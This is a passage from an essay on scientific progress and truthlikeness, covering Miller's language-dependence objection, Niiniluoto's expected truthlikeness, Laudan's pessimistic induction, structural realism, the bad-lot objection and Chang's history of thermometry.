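Miller raised a more basic objection. He calls a day Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Saying whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan describes it completely, and the actual day is all three.

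| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The ranking reverses, though neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed. Logic alone doesn't favor either vocabulary. The new terms need definitions, but that doesn't make them artificial, since a speaker who grew up with them could define "rainy" in the same way, as a day on which "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false.

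In *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Fitelson explains Miller's argument that the accuracy of numerical predictions also depends on language. Suppose two objects move at 20 and 30 meters per second. One theory predicts 21 and 29, and another predicts 22 and 32, so the first is closer on both speeds. Two other numbers describe the same motions: the second speed minus the first, and twice the first speed minus the second. Their true values are both 10. The first theory gives 8 and 13, and the second gives 10 and 12, so the second theory is now closer on both. A difference between speeds is an ordinary quantity in physics, so it is harder to dismiss than "Minnesotan".

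Some realists answer that certain properties are basic in nature, and that mature science gives the best guess at which ones. This is plausible for temperature and rain, but it means scientists need the right basic concepts before they can rank their theories. Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions, because they differ in which situations they place close together. That removes the contradiction, but people who use different concepts would then have no common measure of progress.

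Despite Miller's objection, a process that converges on the truth does so in either vocabulary. The perfect forecast has no errors in either one, and if the errors for both speeds shrink to zero, so do the errors for the two other numbers. The choice of vocabulary matters when judging whether a single replacement of one false theory by another is a step closer to the truth, which is what a comparative judge has to assess.

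### How anyone could tell

Even a perfect definition of "closer to the truth" wouldn't show which theory is closer. Several critics, including Laudan, argue that if scientists can find out the truth, they don't need truthlikeness, and if they can't, they also can't find out how far their theories are from it.

Learning something true can move a belief further from the truth. Suppose an astronomer believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. She validly concludes that there are 100. There are 8, so the numbers her old belief allowed were off by 1 and 92, an average of 46.5, and her new belief is off by 92.

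Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, answers the dilemma by separating real progress from estimated progress. Real progress occurs when a new theory is in fact closer to the truth, whether or not anyone knows it. To estimate progress, an inquirer lists the possible complete truths C₁, C₂ and so on, and gives each a probability on the evidence E. She then works out how close theory H would be to each one, and takes the weighted average:

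Expected truthlikeness of H = Σ P(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(H, Cᵢ)

Here Tr(H, Cᵢ) is how truthlike H would be if Cᵢ were the truth. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow will be hot and gives rain and wind a 90% chance each, independently. Instead of using Tr, she can count mistakes, so a lower number is better. The expected number of mistakes for "cold, rainy and windy" is 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.2. For "hot, dry and still", it is 1.8. She should expect the first forecast to be closer to the truth, even though it is certainly false and the second has a 1% chance of being exactly right. Fallibilists need a measure that allows this, because they want to prefer some theories that they already believe to be false.

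The estimate depends on a distance measure, a list of possibilities and a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes a simple formal language for sorting individuals into finitely many kinds. In this language, the estimate approaches the real value if examples of every existing kind eventually turn up. Philosophers have worked out this result in detail only for such simple languages.

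If the truth isn't on the list, the estimate can be badly wrong. The inquirer in the earlier example became nearly certain that an urn was half white because she had never considered the true share, one third. If she compares two rival estimates, 35% and 60%, she will expect 60% to be closer, since it is 10 points from one half and 35% is 15 points away. In fact, 35% is off by less than 2 points and 60% by nearly 27. Niiniluoto suggests adding "none of the above" to the list and looking for new hypotheses if it comes out best. That could show her that the list is incomplete, but she can't calculate a theory's distance from an answer she hasn't specified.

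The historian of science Thomas Kuhn doubted that it helps to imagine one complete, true account of nature as the goal of science, and proposed measuring progress from where science started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) compares this to measuring a journey by the distance from Helsinki when the destination is San Francisco. Distance from the start shows how close the traveler is to the destination only if there is a single route. Niiniluoto replies that rival theories need only a shared target, the complete truth about their common question in a vocabulary that covers both. Similarly, 10 and 1,000 are both infinitely far from infinity, but 1,000 is closer to a million. But, as the entry accepts, scientists can estimate their distance from such a target only with evidence they already have.

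### Success as evidence

Realists' main evidence is that scientific theories work. Hilary Putnam, Richard Boyd and others argued that it would be a miracle if theories predicted so much so accurately without being at least roughly true. In Niiniluoto's formulation of this no-miracles argument, many theories succeed empirically, and the best explanation is that they are true or truthlike, so we can provisionally conclude that they are truthlike.

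A more cautious version only compares theories with each other. If one theory is more successful than its rival, and being closer to the truth would explain why, scientists may conclude that it is closer. This directly defends the weaker thesis that Laudan thought Peirce hadn't proved, that scientists can tell which of two theories is closer to the truth. The argument doesn't require either theory to be true, or anyone to have thought of the true one.

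Laudan and Bas van Fraassen replied that success needs no such explanation, because scientists discard theories that fail, so the survivors are bound to be successful. Niiniluoto answers that selection explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why those theories keep succeeding. His answer is strongest when the later successes differ in kind from the tests the theories first had to pass.

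For this reason, realists give special weight to novel predictions, which are predictions of facts that nobody used to build the theory. A curve with six adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any six measurements taken at different times, so its fit to them is no evidence that it is right. If it also passes through a seventh, that match is much harder to attribute to the adjustments.

In 1846, Le Verrier used Newton's theory and irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. The astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. A random guess around the zodiac would come that close about once in 180 tries. Suppose an astronomer had given Newton's theory a 10% chance of being roughly right about the planets, and thought that a roughly right theory would succeed in such a test 90% of the time. If the only alternative was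 a lucky guess, the discovery should have raised her probability to about 95%. If Le Verrier had already known the planet's position and adjusted his calculation to match, the agreement should have left her probability almost unchanged.

The result also depends on her initial probability. If it had been one in a thousand, the same discovery would have raised it only to about 14%. She would also have to count failures, such as Le Verrier's later attempt to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, closer to the sun than Mercury, which nobody ever found. So the no-miracles argument is good evidence for someone who already thinks roughly true theories are fairly common among those scientists propose. It has much less force for someone who thinks they are rare, a view that gets some support from Laudan's list of successful theories that scientists later rejected.

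### Old theories as limiting cases

Newton's theory is false, so realists also have to explain how astronomers could use it to find Neptune. They answer that the theory is nearly right under the conditions in which astronomers used it, and that they can calculate how large its errors are from the theory that replaced it.

For example, Newton's formula for the momentum of a body with mass m and speed v is mv. In special relativity it is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Newton's figure is therefore the relativistic one multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²), which is very close to 1 unless v is a sizable fraction of c.

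| Speed | Newton's momentum is too low by |
|---|---|
| Airliner, 250 m/s | 0.35 parts per trillion |
| Earth in its orbit, 30 km/s | 5 parts per billion |
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.5% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 99% | 86% |

The error stays below 1% up to about 42,000 kilometers per second, far faster than anything Newton or Le Verrier observed. Philosophers call the older theory a limiting case of the newer one because the two theories' results converge as v/c approaches zero.

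Einstein's later theory of gravity, general relativity, also accounts for the failure. It implies that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, which matches the discrepancy astronomers measure. The extra turn in each orbit is only about one part in 12.5 million of a full circle, but it adds up over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. For Uranus, the effect per century is more than 10,000 times smaller, so it didn't disrupt the calculation that led to Neptune. General relativity thus explains both why the older theory succeeded with Uranus and why it failed with Mercury, which supports the claim of progress better than a count of successes would.

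The recovery of Newton's predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because physicists partly required it. Measurements had already confirmed those predictions at low speeds, so physicists would have rejected any successor that disagreed with them there. The recovery therefore shows that accurate predictions accumulate, but it shows less about whether descriptions of what lies behind them are improving. Newton's gravity is a force between bodies, whereas in general relativity mass and energy curve space and time. At low speeds and in weak gravity, the two theories give almost the same numbers, but their descriptions of gravity don't converge.

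Niiniluoto replies that two theories can describe the same thing even when both are partly wrong. Hendrik Lorentz and Niels Bohr had different, partly mistaken theories of the electron, but both theories were about electrons. On Niiniluoto's account, a theory refers to whatever real things it describes in the most truthlike way. This makes it possible to compare theories whose concepts differ, but the rule is easy to satisfy. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that some uses of "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, referred to oxygen, which burning things take in. If a theory can be that wrong and still refer to something real, showing that an old theory and its successor are about the same thing does little to show that the successor is more accurate.

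## The view that better theories need not be nearer the truth

Chemists made good use of the phlogiston theory for much of the eighteenth century, but phlogiston does not exist. Critics of scientific realism think such cases are common enough that a theory's success doesn't show it is close to the truth. They mostly accept that later theories are better than earlier ones. Some think "better" means something other than "closer to the truth", and others think scientists can't know whether the better theories are closer to the truth.

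### Progress in solving puzzles

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes a scientific community as an efficient instrument for solving puzzles. For long periods its members share concepts, problems and model solutions, which Kuhn called a paradigm. Some puzzles remain unsolved, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, scientists don't give up a paradigm, even after severe failures, until they have another to replace it. The community itself therefore decides whether to change paradigms by comparing the old one with a rival.

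Kuhn thought scientists accept a new paradigm only if it seems to solve a recognized problem that nothing else can, and promises to keep most of the old paradigm's problem-solving ability, though some is usually lost. The winners train the next generation, so a revolution will look like progress to later scientists whatever it achieved. Kuhn still thought the progress was real. In a 1969 postscript, he argued that an uncommitted observer could tell which of two related theories came later by signs such as the accuracy of its predictions and the number of problems it solves.

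Kuhn denied that successive theories' accounts of what exists move in any consistent direction. Einstein's physics solves puzzles better than Newton's, and Newton's better than Aristotle's. Yet in some important respects, Kuhn wrote, general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. Falling is a plausible example. In Newton's physics, a stone falls because a force pulls it. Neither of the other two theories needs a pulling force, since Aristotle held that falling is the stone's natural motion, and in general relativity the stone follows the curvature of space and time.

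Kuhn compared scientific progress with Darwin's account of evolution, in which natural selection produced the human eye without a plan or goal. Selection among theories could likewise keep producing better instruments even if there is no final truth for them to approach.

But a process can lead to a particular result without aiming at it. A ball dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom, and octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes because light behaves in the same way for both. Kuhn's comparison of science to evolution shows that a historian could explain scientists' choices without mentioning the truth, but those choices might still lead to it. Kuhn also left open what the world must be like for science to keep producing theories that are better instruments. Realists have an answer, though it is hard to test.

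Niiniluoto's reply to Kuhn, that rival theories need only share a question, also helps realists here, because the answers to many questions have not swung back and forth. Chemists, for example, have regarded water as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen since the 1780s. Kuhn's argument is more convincing for fundamental physics, where it implies something close to drift, in which predictions keep improving but descriptions of reality don't settle. Kuhn might have rejected the term "drift", because he saw no way to say what is "really there" independently of any theory.

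Larry Laudan turned Kuhn's idea into a definition of progress. As Dellsén explains in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts*, Laudan distinguished two kinds of problem. Empirical problems are things a theory should explain, such as why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths. Conceptual problems are faults in the theory itself, such as an inconsistency. In his view, science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. The scientists' own research tradition determines what counts as a problem, how much it matters and what would solve it.

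This definition lets scientists recognize progress, which Laudan thought a rational goal required, but it is also very permissive. The philosopher Alexander Bird objects with the case of Nicole Oresme, a medieval scholar who believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. A theory of why it does so would solve a problem for anyone who shared the belief, and would therefore count as progress, even though the blood doesn't split diamonds. A tradition can also progress by deciding that a problem it failed to solve was never a real one. Similarly, the judge in the earlier worked model approved every step as quality fell, because its developers kept refitting it to the latest answer. Laudan's definition would count some kinds of drift as progress, though it doesn't imply that science drifts.

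### Successful theories about things that don't exist

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked the realists' side directly. He broke their position into five theses:

- R1: Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer ones are closer to the truth than older ones on the same subject.
- R2: The terms in these theories refer to things that really exist.
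- R3: Later theories preserve the relations and the apparent objects of earlier ones, so that the earlier theories are limiting cases of the later.
- R4: New theories do and should explain why their predecessors succeeded, as far as they did.
- R5: The first four theses imply that mature sciences should succeed, and they are the best explanation of that success, which therefore confirms realism.

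If R5 is right, successful theories should be the ones whose terms refer to real things. Laudan looked for exceptions and found many, both successful theories whose terms didn't refer to anything real and unsuccessful theories whose terms did.

Nineteenth-century physicists explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarization with theories of the ether, a medium they thought filled space and carried light. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its center, which sounded absurd until experimenters looked and found it. According to Laudan, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, helped scientists explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions. Scientists now think that neither substance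 exists. Laudan listed twelve successful theories about things that don't exist, and he guessed that there were six such theories for every successful theory about real things.

Other theories were about real things and failed for a long time. Atomic theories did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists gave them up. In the nineteenth, William Prout's followers held that heavier atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so the weight of every atom should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. The measurement was accurate, but it counted against a theory that was partly right. Chemists later discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, about three quarters with a weight near 35 and the rest near 37.

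Geology is an even more awkward case for realists, because the theory further from the truth prevailed for decades. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea, and Laudan notes that theories with fixed continents were very successful until the 1960s. Both sides' theories were about real continents. A judge comparing the theories on the results available in 1940 would have preferred the wrong one.

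Laudan also thought that the argument from success assumes what it sets out to prove. People who reject realism deny that a theory's true predictions show that the theory is true. Realists apply the same kind of inference to realism itself when they argue that it is probably true because it predicts the success of science and science succeeds.

Laudan thought realists had not shown that success indicates truth, but he said explicitly that a realist account might still be possible. Others draw a bolder conclusion from the same history, called the pessimistic induction. They argue that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably are too. If they are right, we should expect scientists to go on replacing their theories, but the errors could grow, shrink or stay the same. Laudan's own argument implies only that we can't tell from a theory's success how close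 to the truth it is.

### What survived of the ether

Selective realists answer that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. To derive the bright spot, a physicist needs to know how waves add up and cancel, but not what the ether consists of. Physicists later dropped the ether but kept the wave mathematics, as selective realists would expect.

The philosopher John Worrall developed a version called structural realism in 1989, using another part of Fresnel's work. Fresnel had derived equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Let i be the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The reflected share depends on the direction in which the light vibrates:

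Across the plane of the rays: sin²(i − r)/sin²(i + r)

Within that plane: tan²(i − r)/tan²(i + r)

When light strikes ordinary glass at 56.3 degrees, r is 33.7 degrees, and the two angles add up to 90. The first formula then gives about 15%, and the second gives zero, because the tangent of an angle grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. All the reflected light therefore vibrates in one direction, and polarizing sunglasses cut glare by blocking that light.

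Fresnel thought his equations for light described vibrations in a mechanical ether. Physicists now derive the same equations from Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields, without an ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, meaning the relations that the equations express. On this view, science accumulates true structure even as it replaces its accounts of what has that structure.

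This is probably the best reply to Laudan's list, but it concedes a lot. Laudan had anticipated the selective strategy and pointed out that realists want evidence for a theory to support its deepest claims, including those about unobservable things. If realists can defend only the equations, they lose R2 and keep only a much weaker form of R1. Fresnel's equations are also an unusually favorable example because they survived unchanged. Newton's survive only as approximations, and other old laws, such as those for the ether's density, have no counterpart in later physics because later physics has no ether.

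Selective realism may also depend on hindsight. We can easily see now that the ether was dispensable, but Maxwell thought highly of the evidence for it. If scientists can identify the sound parts of a theory only after another theory has replaced it, selective realism helps historians more than it helps anyone deciding what to believe today.

Realists also object to the statistics behind the pessimistic induction. Laudan picked his twelve theories because they had failed. Twelve failures among 15 successful theories would be a failure rate of 80%, while twelve among 1,200 would be 1%, and the list can't show which rate is closer to the real one. Several entries are also very old, such as the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy and the four humors of medicine. If the yearly output of science doubles every 20 years, fifteen sixteenths of all the science ever done dates from the last 80 years,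 and the list hardly samples that period. But recent theories have had less time to fail. The cases also still count as counterexamples to a strict link between success and truth, since a counterexample doesn't need to come from a random sample.

Mizrahi, in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, adds that today's scientists have better instruments than their predecessors, work in larger teams and can learn from past mistakes. He quotes Bird's comparison with sprinting, in which it would be foolish to conclude that nobody will ever run 100 meters in under 9.5 seconds because nobody has yet. Bird concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Its weakness for the present question is that runners know they are getting faster because a clock measures their times, independently of who people think is fastest. Scientists have a similar check on their predictions, but not on their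 claims about what lies behind the observations.

Kuipers, in *CR as the best explanation of empirical and aesthetic progress*, thinks the right question for the pessimistic induction is whether each past theory was closer to the truth than the one before it. A long series of false theories could pass that test. This is a fair answer to the induction, but it needs evidence that each step was an improvement in truth as well as in success. The case of the geologists who preferred fixed continents shows how a theory can improve in one without improving in the other.

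### The best of a bad lot

Realists often rely on inference to the best explanation, the rule that one may believe whichever theory best explains the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objects to this rule without appealing to history. He points out that scientists can compare only the theories that someone has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, and not just better than its rivals, they must already believe that the true theory is probably among those proposed, a belief that the comparison doesn't supply.

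Suppose doctors have three theories about the cause of a new illness: the water (A), the air (B) or the food (C). All three are false. The true theory, which nobody has thought of, is that an insect causes the illness (D). The doctors survey the patients and get results that had a probability of 60% if A is true, 20% if B is, 5% if C is and 90% if D is. Two more surveys, independent of the first, give results with the same probabilities. The table shows what the doctors should conclude if they start by treating all the theories they know of as equally probable.

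| Surveys | Odds of A to B | Probability of A if they don't know of D | Probability of A if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 71% | 34% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 89% | 30% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 23% |

Adding D to the list doesn't change the odds of A over B or of B over C. Ranking A above B is correct either way, because A fits the evidence better. But A's probability depends on what else is on the list. After the first survey, more evidence makes the doctors more confident in A if they have never thought of D, and less confident if they have.

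Van Fraassen considered several replies to this argument. One is that humans are naturally good at thinking of the right theories, perhaps because evolution shaped their minds. He answered that evolution selects for what worked in the past, which doesn't make new theories about unobservable things likely to be true. Another is that scientists have to choose some theory. The doctors do have to treat their patients, and A is the best guide they have. But acting on a theory doesn't require believing it. A hiker who will freeze if she stays where she is may jump a wide crevasse without expecting to reach the other side.

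Van Fraassen also argued for a stronger claim, that the best available theory is probably false. For any theory, many others that nobody has formulated would explain the evidence equally well, and most of them must be false because they contradict one another. If scientists know nothing else that bears on whether their favorite is true, they should treat it as a random member of this mostly false group. The weak point is the assumption that they know nothing else, since they usually do, and van Fraassen admitted that he thought the argument flawed by his own standards. The basic objection doesn't depend on this argument, and implies only that the doctors can't tell whether they have found the cause or are stuck on a wrong theory for lack of a better one.

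Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compares the doctors' position to knowing that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain and having to say whether he will win the Olympics. He then argues that nobody could be in quite that position, first because scientists can compare a theory with its own denial. Either the water causes the illness or it doesn't, so one of the two claims must be true.

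Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, replies that a bare denial usually explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was a break-in" explains the scene, but "there was no break-in" does not. If theories are judged by how well they explain, almost any theory, including theory A, will beat its own denial. To judge the denial fairly, the doctors would have to know what else could have caused the illness, so they would again need the missing theory.

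Lipton's second argument is better. Scientists rank theories using both evidence and background theories about how their instruments work, which results are relevant and which explanations are plausible. If most of these background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable too. So anyone who grants that scientists rank theories reliably must also grant that their background theories are mostly close to the truth. Scientists chose those background theories, in turn, by ranking earlier lists of candidates. Those lists must therefore often have included something close to the truth, which, according to the objection, nobody had reason to believe.

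He illustrates this with two isolated communities that were equally good at ranking theories in the past. One happened to think of true theories and the other only of wildly false ones. The second community would now be worse at ranking new theories, because it would be using false beliefs to do it.

This defeats the claim that scientists might always rank well and yet always be far from the truth. Lipton accepts that it doesn't show that any particular list contains the truth. Even if the doctors' beliefs about statistics and anatomy were almost entirely correct, and their ranking of A, B and C perfectly reliable, the insect could still be missing from their list. A more determined skeptic could also deny that scientists rank theories reliably. Lipton says this leads back to Hume's general problem of induction, which he doesn't try to solve.

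Other philosophers change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to people who already have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which makes it a tool for the later stages of an inquiry. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that the justification for believing an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with rivals.

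Mizrahi accepts that theory evaluation is comparative, so he concludes only that the winning theory is closer to the truth than its rivals. Under this view, which he calls relative realism, he makes no claim about how close the winner is. If eight theories, T1 to T8, are each nearer the truth than the last, scientists who test only T1 to T4 will choose T4, and those who test only T5 to T8 will choose T8. Both groups are right that their winner is closer to the truth than its rivals, but neither can tell whether it tested the first four theories or the last four.

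Relative realism is easier to defend than R1 and is enough for many purposes, but not for all. In Lipton's example, a doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than the alternatives. Relative realism also assumes that the theory that does better in tests is closer to the truth, which Laudan questioned. Even perfect comparisons don't guarantee convergence on the truth. A series of theories with errors of 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on improves at every step, but its error never falls to 1.

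### Theories that nobody had thought of

Van Fraassen showed that a list of theories might not include the true one. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued from history that this happens regularly. His claim is more about scientists than about theories. Scientists repeatedly believed a theory because they had ruled out every alternative they could think of, but they had not thought of the theory that later replaced it, even though it fitted the evidence they had.

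One of his cases is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin suggested that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. This would explain why children resemble their parents and how they could inherit changes to their parents' bodies. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colors. The transfusions did not affect the offspring's color. Darwin replied that he had never said gemmules travel in the blood.

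Darwin assumed that the parent's body somehow produces the features of the child. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, as two prints from one negative look alike although neither produced the other. That idea accounted for much of the same evidence, and biologists adopted a version of it within a few decades. August Weismann, who did most to establish it, thought that cells become skin or muscle because each receives only part of the hereditary material. According to Stanford, he in turn overlooked the possibility that all cells keep the full set and use different parts of it.

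One reply is that pangenesis was never a well-tested theory. Darwin called it provisional, and it had no successful novel prediction comparable to Fresnel's bright spot. Realists who base their case on such predictions can accept that Darwin lacked the right idea without giving up anything important. This reply works for pangenesis, but less well for the ether theory, which made such predictions and whose supporters had no field theory to compare it with.

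Another reply is that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. If each biologist has a 1% chance of thinking of the right theory, the chance that at least one of 100 finds it is 63%, and for 500 it is over 99%. This assumes that they think independently. If they all learned from the same textbooks, 500 biologists may have little more chance than one, and a language model trained only on its own answers may face a similar limit. Stanford has also argued that peer review and competition for grants now discourage scientists from pursuing radical alternatives. Mizrahi's point about instruments is stronger, because a new instrument can make an alternative obvious to people who would never have imagined it. For example, people who see bacteria through a microscope can then consider them as a possible cause of a disease.

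Stanford's argument also doesn't apply equally everywhere. If a question has only a few possible answers, such as which of two chemicals is in a bottle, scientists can list them all. The argument applies best to remote subjects such as the ultimate constituents of matter, where scientists have no way to survey the possibilities. In those fields, it implies that a mistaken theory will keep winning until somebody thinks of its real competitor. Davey's rule would not prevent this, since the alternative that Darwin missed was not easily available to him.

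## The view that standards can improve without a better standard

A new instrument can reveal a possibility nobody had imagined, but only if scientists have some reason to trust the instrument. They can't check the first good instrument of its kind against a better one, because no better one exists. The philosopher Hasok Chang studied how scientists got around this problem with the thermometer in a 2004 book, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes follow closely. He concluded that people can use a standard they suspect is imperfect to build a better one, then use the new standard to correct the old. He calls this epistemic iteration.

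### The circle in thermometry

A mercury thermometer shows temperature by the height of a column of mercury in a glass tube. Its maker marks the height in melting ice as 0 and the height in boiling water as 100, and divides the space between them equally. The halfway mark is at 50 degrees only if mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To check that, she would have to plot mercury's volume against the true temperature, which she can't know without a thermometer she already trusts. She might use a theory of heat to work out how mercury expands, but scientists need thermometers to test theories of heat. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls that this circle left him "completely stuck".

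The choice of liquid greatly affects a thermometer's reading. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer marked the same way reads 44, and a water thermometer reads 26.

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees ought to give 50, so the best thermometer should be the one that reads 50 in the mixture. Mercury did best. In a mixture that De Luc calculated to be at 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But his calculation assumed that water needs as much heat to warm from 10 to 15 degrees as from 70 to 75. According to the NYU notes, John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Testing De Luc's assumption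 by measurement would have required a thermometer that was already trustworthy.

### From sensation to numbers

Before people had instruments to measure temperature, their standard was whether one thing felt warmer than another. They noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises when the surroundings feel warmer and falls when they feel colder. Such a tube, with no numbers on it, is called a thermoscope. It can only rank temperatures, and at first people trusted it mainly because it agreed with what they felt.

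Scientists nevertheless came to trust the thermoscope more than their own skin. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives one reading. The two sensations contradict each other, so touch, the old standard, reveals its own fault even to someone who doesn't yet trust the thermoscope.

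To put numbers on the tube, scientists needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They could look for these with a thermoscope, since the liquid only has to return to the same height each time. But the temperature of boiling water turned out to be less steady than it seemed. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776, when even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, then heated the water to 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists eventually found that the steam above boiling water has a steadier temperature than the water itself, and Henry Cavendish recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam.

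### Regnault's test

The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to reject some thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this comparability. In work published in 1847, Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air.

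| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200°C | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300°C | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers agree at 100 because their makers set them to agree there. At 350 they differ by 6.5 degrees, so at least one must be wrong, whatever the true temperature is. Air thermometers with different air densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

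His test relies on very little theory. It assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can prove. Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to correct for the air in its connecting tubes. This was safe because there was so little air there that an error of a degree or two hardly affected the result.

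Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Thermometers that all read 20 degrees in any weather would pass. Two types of thermometer could also each be consistent and still disagree, and the test wouldn't show which was right. Regnault found that not all gases behave alike. A thermometer filled with a different gas read 317.7 when the air thermometer read 320.7. If air expanded unevenly, every air thermometer would share the error, and comparing them would reveal little or nothing.

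### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular material. He based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of engines that take in heat at a high temperature, turn some of it into work and release the rest at a lower temperature. In a perfect engine, with no friction or wasted heat, the share that becomes work depends only on the two temperatures, whatever material the engine uses. *A History of Thermodynamics* (Saslow, 2020) describes how Thomson used this relation to define absolute temperature.

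On Thomson's first scale, from 1848, a unit of heat that drops by one degree yields the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. In 1854, after accepting James Joule's evidence that heat is converted into work, he adopted a different definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and releases heat Q₂ at T₂, then

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

For example, if an engine takes in 373 units of heat from boiling water and releases 273 to melting ice, the two temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273. If scientists set the difference between them at 100 degrees, the temperatures must be 373 and 273 degrees above absolute zero.

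Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson used gases instead. An ideal gas would measure absolute temperature exactly, and it would stay at the same temperature when forced through a narrow opening. Real air cools slightly, and they used the amount of cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. At 300 degrees, the thermometer reads about 0.4 degrees too low.

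Regnault's comparison could hardly have revealed this error. The error is roughly proportional to the density of the air, and one of his thermometers held air about three quarters as dense as the air in the other. The two would have differed by only about 0.1 degrees at 300, which is less than the differences he found anyway. Joule and Thomson could detect the shared error because they measured something else about the gas.

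They still needed ordinary thermometers to measure the cooling, and their formulas contained the absolute temperature they were trying to find. The NYU notes describe an 1887 method, due to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, that makes this circle harmless. It writes the behavior of a real gas with pressure p and volume v as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice, and φ is the gas's departure from ideal behavior. To calculate φ, a scientist first uses the uncorrected air reading in place of T. She uses the result to correct the thermometer, calculates φ again from the corrected reading, and repeats. At 300°C, an error of 0.4 degrees in T changes φ by only about 0.2%, so the second correction is hundreds of times smaller than the first. Chang adds that scientists have to check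 that the corrections shrink like this for each gas, and that thermometers with different gases end up at the same temperature.

### Enrichment, self-correction and truth

Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress by iteration. In one, enrichment, scientists keep the existing system and make it more precise or extend it. Adding numbers to a thermoscope and measuring colder things were both enrichment. To plan an experiment on the freezing point of mercury, Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical one, and they all gave a freezing point of about −40°C, close to the modern value of −38.8°C.

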